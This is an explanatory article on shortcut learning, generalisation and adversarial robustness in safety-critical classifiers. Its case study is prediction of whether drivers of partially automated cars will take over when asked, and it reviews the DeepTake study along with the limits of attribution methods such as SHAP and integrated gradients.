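# Generalisation and adversarial robustness of safety-critical classifiers trained on narrow scenario sets

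## What these classifiers decide and how narrow their training data is

A classifier is a program that sorts an input into one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might label a medical scan "tumour" or "no tumour", or a patch of camera image "pedestrian" or "background". A classifier is safety-critical when a wrong answer can get someone hurt. Most modern classifiers learn from labelled examples, and for safety-critical tasks good examples are scarce because the events that matter are rare, dangerous to stage and expensive to record. Developers often train on recordings of a few dozen people in a handful of staged situations. The resulting classifier may score well on more data of the same kind but fail in conditions nobody recorded, which is a failure of generalisation. It may also lack adversarial robustness, meaning that its answer can change when a sensor reading moves slightly.

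Partially self-driving cars are a clear example of both problems. They must sometimes hand control back to the driver, and several research groups have trained classifiers to predict whether the driver will take it.

### Takeover requests and the levels of automation

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road for hazards and steps in when necessary. At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task, including hazard detection, as long as the car stays inside the system's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for. These can include road type, weather, light and location. The person in the seat may stop supervising but must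 be ready to drive when the system signals. SAE calls this signal a "request to intervene", though most researchers call it a takeover request.

A small number of Level 3 cars are on the road. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) reports that three companies had put such systems on sale by August 2025: Honda in Japan, Mercedes-Benz in Germany and parts of the United States, and BMW in Germany. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Those rules still provide for a human "fallback user", according to the glossary *Automated Driving Roles*, so the handover problem remains.

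Handover times vary enormously. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. The distributions usually have a long right tail, so a good many drivers need far more time than the average. An existing UN regulation for Level 3 lane-keeping systems requires at least 10 seconds for the transition. Hua and colleagues judge that this is often enough for a driver doing something undemanding, but that sudden obstacles or a deeply absorbing task may call for more. They also describe studies in which people slept or left the driver's seat, and no fixed number of seconds is obviously right for them. A classifier is attractive because it could let a car predict how its driver will respond and adjust accordingly.

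### Three decisions that are easy to confuse

"Takeover prediction" can refer to any of three decisions, each with its own inputs and its own costs of error.

One decision is whether the car should ask the driver to take over. The evidence comes mostly from the road ahead, the state of the sensors and the edge of the operational design domain, rather than from the driver. If the classifier misses a case, the car reaches its limits without warning the driver. A supervising driver at Level 2 may still notice, but a driver at Level 3 is allowed to be looking elsewhere. False alarms interrupt and startle drivers, who learn to distrust the signal. The timing of a request matters as much as the decision to make it. Liang and colleagues define a "takeover buffer" as the time budget the car offers minus the time the driver needs. When the buffer is negative, the driver acts before understanding the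 situation, and tight budgets provoke over-reactions. Drivers can also mistake very early requests for false alarms and decide not to respond.

A separate decision is whether the driver will respond to a takeover request, and how fast and how well. The evidence includes the driver's eyes, pulse and current activity, and an alarm indicates that the driver is not expected to cope. If the classifier misses such a driver, control of a moving car passes to someone who is asleep or engrossed in something else. A false alarm prompts a capable driver to put the phone down, or makes the car slow or stop unnecessarily. A single miss is plainly worse than a single false alarm, but false alarms are likely to be far more common because most takeovers go well.

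That imbalance also makes headline accuracy hard to interpret. In *Predicting Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2020) pooled two simulator experiments, with usable data from 129 drivers and 828 takeovers. They labelled a takeover bad if it ended in a collision or if any of several measures, such as reaction time or peak acceleration, was more than two standard deviations worse than the mean. This gave 719 good takeovers and 109 bad ones. Their best model reached an accuracy of 84.3%, but always predicting "good" would have scored 86.8%. The model did identify some bad takeovers, though probably only a little over a third of them. That estimate assumes the reported precision (64.5%) and recall (63.9%) are averages over the good and bad classes, because they don't fit the accuracy otherwise.

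The remaining decision is whether the driver is about to take over unasked. For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) lent Porsche employees test cars for a week of commuting with a Level 1 system, which controls speed but leaves the steering to the driver. After each intervention, the drivers recorded the reason aloud. The 17 drivers whose data the team kept produced 3,335 annotated interventions in 4,334 kilometres, roughly one every 1.3 kilometres. Some were necessary because the system does not handle red lights or give-way situations, and some corrected wrong map or sensor data. The most common kind only adjusted the car's behaviour to the driver's taste, for instance by taking a bend faster. All 17 drivers said they would be more satisfied if they had to intervene less. When a classifier fails to predict an intervention,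 the usual result is discomfort, because the car continues at a speed the driver dislikes until the driver corrects it. A false alarm makes the car change its behaviour when the driver didn't want it to. Errors are more serious when the driver is stepping in because the system has met something it cannot handle, and a classifier trained mainly on matters of taste may have had few such cases in its training data.

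A good score on one of these decisions is weak evidence of a good score on the others. For example, a driver who brakes for a red light without being asked is attentive by definition, but a driver's response to a request is hardest to predict when the driver is inattentive.

### The terms, with a driving example for each

Suppose a classifier uses a few measurements of a driver to predict "will respond" or "will not respond". A cue is any input feature, or pattern of features, that it uses to make this prediction, such as the number of seconds since the driver last looked at the road. Some cues are shortcuts, which predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. For example, if everyone who missed an alarm in the experiment was reading on a tablet, tablet use would predict missed alarms well in the laboratory, but a classifier relying on it could wrongly predict that a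 sleeping driver with empty hands will respond.

The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the classifier's output changes. With a single input, it is a threshold. For example, a classifier that outputs "will respond" when the last glance at the road was less than 4 seconds ago has its boundary at 4 seconds. With twenty inputs, the boundary is a surface in twenty-dimensional space, which nobody can inspect by eye.

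A scenario is a described driving situation that specifies the road, weather, light, traffic, triggering event and what the driver is doing. "Dry motorway at dusk, light traffic, stationary lorry ahead, driver texting" is one scenario, and the same situation in rain is another. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is later used on. For example, pupils widen in the dark, so a classifier trained on pupil sizes measured in a bright room will receive larger values on a night drive, even from the same driver in the same state of mind.

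An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly, within stated limits, so that the classifier's answer becomes wrong. For example, if a driver glanced at the road 3.9 seconds ago and will in fact respond, adding 0.2 seconds to the measurement switches the threshold classifier above to "will not respond". The test looks for the worst change within the perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed. The change could come from an attacker or from an ordinary eye tracker error of 0.2 seconds.

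### DeepTake, a classifier built on five situations

*DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) presents a system, built by a team at the University of Virginia and Bar-Ilan University, that jointly predicts whether a driver will respond to a takeover request, how quickly, and how well. The paper describes the system's design, results and weaknesses in unusual detail, so it remains a useful case five years later, though neither its data nor its methods are now state of the art.

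The team recruited 20 people aged 18 to 30 through the university, none of whom had used an automated vehicle before. They dropped three because of missing sensor data, leaving 17. Each person sat at a desktop simulator with a 30-inch monitor and a gaming steering wheel, wearing eye-tracking glasses and a sensor for pulse and skin conductance. The simulated car drove itself along a four-lane rural highway in sunny weather, following a lead car with no other traffic around. During the drive, participants talked with the experimenter, used their phones, read articles on a tablet or solved arithmetic problems.

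The researchers designed five situations that might call for a takeover, with incidents appearing in the car's own lane. Every driver went through 45 alarm events in three sessions of 15. In 18 events a tone correctly announced a hazard about 13 seconds ahead, in another 18 it sounded with no hazard present, and in the remaining 9 there was a hazard but no tone. The researchers included the faulty alarms deliberately to keep drivers from trusting the system too much. Drivers took over by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel at once.

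From each event the team took the 10 seconds of data before the takeover request and nothing after it. They also withheld the type of alarm from the network, since it would have revealed what was about to happen. The published list has 21 features:

| Source | Features |
|---|---|
| Eyes | gaze position, pupil size, time to first fixation, fixation duration, fixation sequence |
| Pulse | three measures of heart rate variability |
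| Skin conductance | number and height of peaks |
| Questionnaire | gender, perceived workload, perceived stress |
| Activity | conversation, phone, reading or arithmetic |
| Vehicle | distance to the lane on each side, distance to the hazard, steering angle, throttle, brake, speed |

These features fed a small neural network with three hidden layers of 23, 14 and 8 units. The team trained one version for each prediction, changing only the output layer and the learned weights. Some outcomes were much rarer than others, so they added synthetic examples of the rare ones by interpolating between real cases.

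Whether the driver would respond was a yes-or-no label. Response time had three classes: under 2.6 seconds, 2.6 to 6.1 seconds, and longer. Response quality also had three classes, based on how far the car moved sideways. A shift of 3.5 to 7 metres (about one lane) was high quality, 7 to 10 metres was medium, and less than 3.5 metres (staying in the lane) was low. These thresholds make sense when an obstacle blocks the lane. But Du and colleagues also staged a bend where the lane markings had disappeared. A good driver stays in the lane there, and these thresholds would label that response low quality. The labels, as well as the inputs, therefore reflect a narrow set of scenarios.

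DeepTake was 96% accurate at predicting whether the driver would respond, 93% for response time and 83% for takeover quality. Earlier classifiers of takeover time or quality scored between 61% and 79%, but on different data and with different class definitions. DeepTake's lead over six other methods tested on its own data was clearest for response time, where the next best, a tree-based method called regularized greedy forest, reached 73%. The same method reached 82% for quality. DeepTake's accuracy for response time fell to 77% when the times were split into five classes. The paper's text does not give the share of events that ended in a takeover, so the 96% cannot be compared with the accuracy of always predicting the same outcome.

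Pakdamanian and colleagues count about 2 million observations, but these are individual sensor readings, 2,560 for each of 765 events, and they come from only 17 people. Readings from the same person within the same 10 seconds are nearly identical. In cross-validation, the team kept each participant's data on one side of the split, so the network was never tested on someone whose data it had trained on. They report no comparable test for situations, in which the network would have trained on four of the five and been tested on the fifth. The measured ranges are also narrow. The distance to the hazard, for example, runs only from 98 to 131 metres.

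Larger datasets followed, including BATON, and Schwager and colleagues recorded 3,335 interventions on real roads. But their dataset has no more drivers than DeepTake's and covers takeovers that drivers made without being asked, so it cannot simply replace the missing scenarios.

### New scenarios and small input changes

DeepTake acknowledges this problem in its limitations section, which says the network may have "emphasized more on few features that frequently appeared in TORs" (takeover requests) and might do less well in more scenarios. A result from Du and colleagues gives this concern some support. When they gave their own model only three facts about the staged situation (traffic density, warning time, and whether the driver had to keep or change lanes) and no data about the driver, accuracy fell from 84.3% with the full set of sensors to 75.8%, but the F1 score, which combines precision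 and recall, fell only from 64.0% to 61.1%.

As a remedy, DeepTake calls for experiments on the network's decision boundaries with "different adversarial training techniques", which train a network on the worst input changes that an algorithm can find within a perturbation budget. The paper already reports some sensitivity and robustness checks with a verification tool, and it lists feature-importance analysis as future work. However, adversarial training addresses small changes to familiar inputs, which is a different problem from the new scenarios in the paper's caveat.

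Testing whether the classifier works in new scenarios requires examples, labelled with what the driver actually did, from conditions the training data lacked, such as night, rain, heavy traffic or a sixth kind of incident. In these conditions, the inputs may be far from anything in the training set, and the relation between cue and outcome may also have changed. For example, a long look at a tablet might predict a different outcome on an empty highway than in a traffic jam where the driver looks up every few seconds.

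A classifier *f* is robust to small changes in an input *x* that it classifies correctly if *f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) for every change δ no larger than ε. Testing this requires the trained network, some existing inputs and a defensible choice of ε, but no new drivers or roads.

A classifier can be robust to small input changes and still generalise poorly, and the reverse is also possible. If a classifier always answers "will respond", no change to the input changes its output, but it is wrong about every driver who has fallen asleep. Another classifier might rely on a cue that works by day and night, on motorways and in towns, but place so many drivers close to its threshold that ordinary eye-tracker noise flips its answers. Adversarial training is worth trying on the second classifier. It gives the first no information about sleeping drivers, because their measurements differ by more than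 a small change from those of someone who is awake and reading.

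## Why a classifier comes to rely on a few frequent cues

The weakness that DeepTake's limitations section describes is common among trained classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. It learned this rule through ordinary training, which favours such rules for several reasons.

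### What average training error rewards

Training needs labelled examples (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ) and a loss function ℓ, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The algorithm searches for the weights *w* that minimise the average loss:

*L*(*w*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*_w(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Training starts from small random weights and computes the gradient of the loss *L*, meaning how much *L* would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers *L*, and repeats the process thousands of times. If an input agrees with the label more often than not, putting some weight on it lowers *L*, so its weight grows.

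The training objective uses only inputs and labels, and has no term for why an input goes with a label. Training therefore treats a cue that causes the outcome the same as one that merely accompanied it in the laboratory, if both predict equally well in the sample.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with images of stars and moons. In their training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. A classifier could therefore separate them by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. A small network learned location, and its accuracy dropped to chance when the objects appeared in different positions. Most people would use shape, but location fits the training images equally well.

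### An example with two cues

Suppose a classifier uses two yes-or-no cues to predict whether a driver will respond to a takeover request. The genuine cue, such as a recent glance at the road, matches the outcome 80% of the time in all settings. The shortcut, such as empty hands, matches the outcome 95% of the time in the training data. Both outcomes are equally common, and the cues are independent given the outcome.

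The best way to combine such cues is to weight each one's vote by its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and add up the votes. The genuine cue gets a weight of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 and the shortcut gets ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Because the shortcut's weight is larger, the classifier follows the shortcut whenever the two cues disagree, and the genuine cue affects only how confident the classifier is.

During training, following the shortcut when the cues disagree is the right policy. The cues disagree in 23% of cases, and the shortcut is correct in 83% of those. The classifier is 95% accurate, compared with 80% for the genuine cue alone. In a setting where the shortcut is uninformative and matches the outcome half the time, the classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, while the genuine cue alone would still give 80%. The classifier is also overconfident in this setting. When both cues agree, it still assigns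 its answer a probability of nearly 99%, but is correct only 80% of the time.

It would take three genuine cues of the same quality to outweigh the shortcut, since two add up to only 2.77 and the shortcut's weight is 2.94. More data of the same kind would not help, because it would only estimate the same weights more precisely.

### The preference for simple features

In that example, the classifier relied on the shortcut because the shortcut predicted the training labels better. Neural networks can also rely on a less predictive cue if it is simpler. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using only that feature. In one of the paper's datasets, each image had a handwritten digit placed above a photograph. Zeros always appeared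 with cars and ones with trucks, so either half identified the class.

To find out which half of each image the networks used, the team shuffled one half at a time across the test images. Shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance, but shuffling the photographs made no difference, so the networks had ignored the photographs entirely. In a synthetic dataset, the networks relied on the simplest feature even though it could reach only 95% accuracy and every complex feature could reach 100%. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined this bias rigorously and established it for networks with a single hidden layer.

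One explanation treats learning as data compression. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026), the cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it, *K*, plus the number of training examples *N* times the extra bits per example, *D*, needed to correct its predictions. A complex rule becomes the cheaper one when

*N* > (*K*_complex − *K*_simple) / (*D*_simple − *D*_complex)

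Small datasets therefore favour simple rules. The team tested this by training networks on different-sized datasets of digit images with added colours and watermarks, and recording where the networks switched from one feature to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

A larger takeover study can make the classifier switch to the complex rule only if that rule predicts the training labels better than the simple one, which makes the formula's denominator positive. In the two-cue example, the genuine cue predicts the labels worse, so no amount of data from the same situations would produce a switch.

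### Gradient starvation

A cue that the network learns early can also prevent it from learning others. With the usual loss function, each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. At the start, *p* is about 0.5. Once the early cue has raised it to 0.99, the example contributes a fiftieth of what it did at the start. This reduction applies to every cue in the example, so the weights of the remaining cues almost stop growing, however informative those cues are.

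Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this gradient starvation. They analysed a class in which every example contains one feature and only a fraction λ also contains a second. Neither feature ever occurs in the other class, so each is perfect evidence. If training stops when the network's confidence on the class reaches 1 − δ, its confidence in an example that has only the second feature is at most

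1 / (1 + (δ/(1 − δ))^λ)

For a feature present in a tenth of the examples, and training that continues to 99.99% confidence, the limit is 72%.

The same team also brightened every dog and darkened every cat in a set of photographs, leaving features such as whiskers and ears visible, then trained a standard network to tell the dogs from the cats. It scored 100% on both the training images and test images altered in the same way, but 43.2% on unaltered photographs, which is worse than guessing.

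Standard adjustments to training don't necessarily stop a network from relying on too few features. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) presents a two-dimensional problem in which one feature is just enough to separate the classes, and the network ignores the other. It still ignored the second feature with longer training, weight decay, dropout or a different optimiser.

Exceptions, meaning training examples that the shortcut misclassifies, keep the gradient from vanishing. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a two-layer network where the true label depends on whether two inputs differ, while a third input is a simple shortcut. They proved that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast, and that the shortcut then suppresses the true rule. If exceptions are vanishingly rare, the trained network classifies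 nearly all ordinary examples correctly and nearly all exceptions incorrectly, even with enough data to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut. In their simulations with more exceptions, the network eventually learned the true rule too but never dropped the shortcut. For a takeover classifier, the valuable exceptions would be drivers who respond promptly while holding a tablet, and drivers with empty hands who don't respond at all.

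### Attraction, adoption and failure

A shortcut in the training data does not always make a classifier fail. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) shows that the classifier must also come to follow the shortcut, and the shortcut must then predict the label poorly in the new setting. In Li's model, a linear classifier has one genuine cue and one shortcut, both binary. It is trained by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Li describes each cue by its correlation with the label, which is twice the agreement rate minus one. The genuine cue has correlation γ everywhere, while the shortcut has correlation ρ_train on average in training and ρ_test in the new setting. A classifier that follows a cue with correlation ρ has an error rate of (1 − ρ)/2, and comparing these rates gives the conditions for each step.

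| Stage | Condition | In the two-cue example |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction: training pushes the shortcut's weight above zero | ρ_train > 0 | 0.9 > 0 |
| Adoption: the shortcut decides every disagreement | ρ_train > γ | 0.9 > 0.6 |
| Failure: after adoption, more errors than the genuine cue alone | ρ_test < γ | 0 < 0.6 |
| Worse than guessing, after adoption | ρ_test < 0 | not met at ρ_test = 0 |

When the classifier fails, its extra error is (γ − ρ_test)/2. In the two-cue example, that is 0.30, the gap between 80% and 50% accuracy.

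Attraction to a shortcut can be harmless on its own. If the genuine cue is perfect (γ = 1) and the shortcut is not, the trained classifier still puts some weight on the shortcut, but always less than on the genuine cue, and it makes no errors in any setting. Showing that a classifier uses a shortcut to some degree is therefore a weaker finding than showing that the shortcut can outweigh all the other cues.

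Relying on a shortcut can also be harmless. In one simulation, Li set the genuine cue's correlation with the label (γ) to 0.55 and the shortcut's (ρ_train) to 0.80, then tested the same trained classifiers in two new settings that the training data could not distinguish. In the first, the shortcut's correlation reverses to −0.30, and following it gives 65% errors. In the second, the correlation only weakens to 0.70, and following the shortcut gives 15% errors, fewer than the 22.5% from following the genuine cue.

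A learner is likely to adopt the shortcut even when the sample is small. If it picks whichever of the two cues makes fewer errors on *n* independent examples, the probability that it picks the shortcut is at least 1 − exp(−*n*(ρ_train − γ)²/8). With the two-cue numbers, this lower bound is 67% for 100 examples and 99.6% for 500.

The thresholds are exact only for this model. Shah and colleagues found that neural networks adopted a simple feature that predicted the label less well than other features did, so an assessor cannot assume that a network is safe just because ρ_train is below γ.

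### What robot experiments add about dataset diversity

Work on robots shows that the arrangement of variety in training data matters as much as the amount, so collecting more varied data may not be enough. A robot policy is a program that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements. It learns from recorded demonstrations much as a classifier learns from labelled examples. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million recordings from many separate collections. Only 165 of its 182,158 tasks occur in more than one collection. Each collection also has its own typical scenes and camera positions, so a policy can identify the task from the look of the image without using the instruction.

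The team put this in a formula for two collections that share no tasks and no viewpoints. Normalised mutual information measures how much the viewpoint reveals about the task, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). It equals 4/(*C* + 4), where *C* is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints inside the two collections, measured as entropy in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each collection, *C* is 0 and the measure is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, *C* is 8 and the measure drops to a third.

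In simulation, the researchers trained three policies to put a bowl on a plate, with 200 demonstrations per task. Half of the data paired certain bowl positions with one range of camera angles, and the other half paired different positions with a different range. The researchers then tested the policies with the pairings swapped. When each range was narrow and the two were far apart, all three policies failed every time, typically reaching for the bowl position paired with that camera angle in training. All three succeeded some of the time when the ranges were wider or closer together. Adding bowl positions helped the two policies that received written instructions, but not the one that worked from images alone.

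Adding variety also did harm when the team raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. The success rate of MiniVLA, the policy they tested, fell to zero because each new viewpoint was another cue that identified the task.

They then repeated the basic test on a real robot arm, using π0, a policy that its developers had already trained on large robot datasets. The arm learned to move one object from 20 demonstrations recorded by the left camera, and another object from 20 recorded by the right camera.

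| Training data | Success on swapped pairings | Shortcut behaviour (0 = none, 1 = always) |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0.75 | 0 |
| Original recordings plus computer-generated views from the other camera | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The figures are rough because people scored the shortcut behaviour from videos, with only ten trials per condition. Adding the third object also made the dataset larger, which might account for some of the gain. But the generated views also helped, without any new demonstrations, which supports the explanation that the gain comes from breaking the link between camera and task.

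A takeover study that recorded texting drivers only on motorways and reading drivers only in towns would have the same problem, however many drivers it recruited. DeepTake had a different limitation, because its road and weather never varied. A classifier cannot learn to use a constant condition as a cue, but the data then gives no evidence on whether the other cues still work when that condition changes.

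### Why the usual safeguards miss it

Early stopping ends training when the error on a held-out validation set stops falling, which limits memorisation of individual examples. However, if the validation set comes from the same scenarios as the training set, relying on a few frequent cues lowers the error on both, and early stopping does not detect this reliance.

Stopping training at the right moment might still help in principle. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained small networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 after adding a single coloured pixel that revealed the label. In many runs, accuracy on these images and on clean ones rose together for hundreds of steps before a lasting gap opened. But Monin needed the clean images to locate the gap. A predictor that used only signals from training, such as confidence and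 gradient size, predicted whether a gap would open within 200 steps with 74% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 58% on a different type of network.

LaBonte and Muthukumar found the opposite order. Their network learned the shortcut first, so stopping training early would leave it with only the shortcut. The difference may depend on how strong the shortcut's signal is, since a one-pixel shortcut is faint. In the toy model of *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the shortcut takes precedence when its strength multiplied by its correlation with the label exceeds the strength of the genuine feature. A developer without any shortcut-free data cannot tell which order applies.

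Cross-validation can miss shortcuts for the same reason. It divides the data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been tested. In the two-cue example, the shortcut agrees with the label about 95% of the time in every part, so a classifier that relies on it scores about 95% in every test. Splitting by driver, as DeepTake did, exposes cues that work only for particular people, but a cue tied to DeepTake's five situations would still work in every fold. Consistent scores across folds show that a cue is stable within the experiment, but a shortcut can be stable there too.

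SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique), the interpolation method behind DeepTake's synthetic examples, addresses a different problem. It takes a rare example *x*ₐ, picks one of its nearest neighbours *x*_b in the same class, and creates

*x*_new = *x*ₐ + *u*(*x*_b − *x*ₐ)

where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. If two drivers who missed an alarm had last looked at the road 6 and 10 seconds earlier, SMOTE might add an imaginary driver at 7 seconds. This makes it harder for a classifier to do well in training by always predicting the common outcome, which is a real benefit.

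Every synthetic measurement lies between two recorded ones, though. If all the recorded missed alarms happened on a sunny highway, all the synthetic ones do too, and if nearly all involved a tablet, so do nearly all the synthetic ones. Equal class sizes don't remove shortcuts anyway, since the classes in the two-cue example were equal from the start. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the preference for simple features can do harm even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, when one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

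### When a frequent cue is a good one

Frequency or simplicity alone is no reason to distrust a cue. A driver whose eyes have been closed for ten seconds is unlikely to respond quickly on any road, so it is reasonable for a classifier to rely heavily on closed eyes. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule is the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder", and that in safety-critical work the aim may be to improve on human judgement.

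Ignoring weaker cues can also improve generalisation. *Gradient Starvation* notes that when training and test data share a dominant feature, starvation keeps the network from fitting less reliable ones. Marty and colleagues found a case where simplicity bias was protective. In their digit images, watermarks predicted the label very well, but only in particular environments, and they were complicated to learn. Networks trained on moderate amounts of data relied on the digit's shape, which worked in every environment, but with more data they switched to the watermarks and did worse in new environments.

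In the two-cue example, the shortcut beats the genuine cue whenever it agrees with the outcome more than 80% of the time. Even if the shortcut became uninformative in some conditions, such as at night, the classifier relying on it would have the higher average accuracy as long as those conditions made up less than a third of all driving. With night driving at 10%, it would average 90.5%, against 80% for a classifier using the genuine cue. A developer who looked only at the average would therefore choose the shortcut classifier, even though it would do no better than chance at night.

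## Finding out which cues a trained classifier uses

A classifier can score well on a test by relying on a shortcut, so finding shortcuts requires examining the inputs and the trained classifier directly. The easiest check requires only the list of inputs and should come first, because one bad input can make every later result meaningless.

### Inputs that contain or follow the label

Label leakage occurs when an input carries information about the outcome that the classifier would not have once deployed. An auditor can catch many leaks by writing down, for each input, what produces it, when it is recorded and whether the label was computed from it.

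*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of everyday drives with Level 2 assistance. One of its minor tasks is to recognise what the car is doing, such as braking or turning. The team used rules to compute the labels for this task from signals that were also inputs to the classifier. For example, "braking" means that the brake was pressed or that acceleration was below −0.35 m/s². A network that received all the vehicle signals reached an F1 score of 0.889, averaged over seven classes. Without the nine signals used in the rules, it reached 0.577, against 0.14 for guessing, so much of the higher score came from reconstructing the rules.

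Timing errors are harder to spot. DeepTake's inputs end at the takeover request, but its silent failures, in which a hazard appeared and no tone sounded, had no request. Pakdamanian and colleagues include these events in their data but don't say when the input window ends for them. The inputs exclude the driver's reaction to the hazard if the window ends when the hazard comes within range, but include it if the window ends when the driver presses the takeover buttons.

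### Three ways of scoring inputs

The next step is to estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Attribution methods do this by scoring each input, and three are especially common.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of an input and runs the classifier on them. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving the closest copies the most weight, and uses the formula's coefficients as scores. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) notes that the scores can depend on how LIME alters the copies, and that a linear formula may fit a highly non-linear classifier badly.

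Integrated gradients compares the input *x* with a baseline *b*, such as an average driver. It moves in a straight line from *b* to *x* and adds up the classifier's sensitivity to each input along the way:

score_j = (*x*_j − *b*_j) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*_j (*b* + α(*x* − *b*)) dα

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from baseline values and switches the inputs to the driver's actual values one at a time. If *v*(*S*) is the average output after switching the set of inputs *S*, then

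score_j = the average of *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) over every possible order of switching

DeepTake's 21 features have about two million possible sets *S*, so practical software has to use approximations. Common implementations also assume that the inputs are independent, which can give misleading scores when they are correlated, according to *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*. In takeover data, the classifier may be run on combinations of inputs that no driver could produce, such as reading a tablet with every fixation on the road.

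All three methods give the right answer for a simple classifier. The two-cue classifier described earlier has log-odds of 1.39*a* + 2.94*b*, where *a* is the genuine cue and *b* is the shortcut. Each cue is +1 for "will respond" and −1 for "will not". With a baseline of zero and both cues at +1, each method attributes 1.39 to the genuine cue and 2.94 to the shortcut, so an auditor would correctly conclude that the shortcut dominates.

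### How attributions mislead

Integrated gradients and SHAP can both give a score of zero to a cue that a neural network relies on. Both methods are "complete", meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output for an input and the average output for the baseline. Suppose a classifier uses only pupil size, and its predicted probability of a response is 0.6 at 3 mm, 0.9 at 4 mm and 0.6 at 5 mm. With a baseline of 3 mm, pupil size gets a score of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for a driver whose pupils measure 5 mm, even though the output would be 0.3 higher at 4 mm.

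*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. If an attribution method is complete and linear (it treats an input that does not interact with others as if it stood alone), a user cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing when deciding whether a network is locally sensitive to a feature. The result covers the worst case over all the functions a reasonably flexible network could represent, so a particular SHAP ranking may still be right, but the ranking alone cannot establish that. The paper also reports failures in experiments on eight standard datasets.

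A direct test on images was even less encouraging. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, and the third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUROC (the chance that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat) was 0.92 on similar images but 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

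Five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a form of SHAP, highlighted the watermark in all three groups of networks, even those that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the watermark area's importance score, while whether the watermark had been linked to the animal in training explained at most 3%. The attribution maps looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter, which uses no trained network.

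Takeover data is usually numeric. On such data, integrated gradients can give an extreme reading a high score even if the network is only mildly sensitive to it, because the method multiplies the network's sensitivity to each input by that input's distance from the baseline.

Image attributions can also miss a shortcut. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to rely on a red patch in training pictures of sheep, and then often classified sheep without the patch as cows. A standard attribution map of such a mistake cannot highlight the patch, because it isn't in the picture. A table of driver measurements is less prone to this problem, since "no tablet" is a recorded value and can receive a score.

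### Three methods on a takeover-time network

Safe-SCAD, a research project on the safety of shared control in automated driving, applied three attribution methods to a network that predicts takeover time, using 3,000 samples. Fixation sequence, fixation start and manual steering-wheel angle all ranked high.

Agreement among several attribution methods is limited evidence that their scores are correct. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores with the effects of directly changing features inside language models, and found that closer agreement among the methods did not mean their scores matched those effects better. Takeover networks are very different from language models, but the same caution applies because methods that share a baseline or depend on the same gradients can make the same errors.

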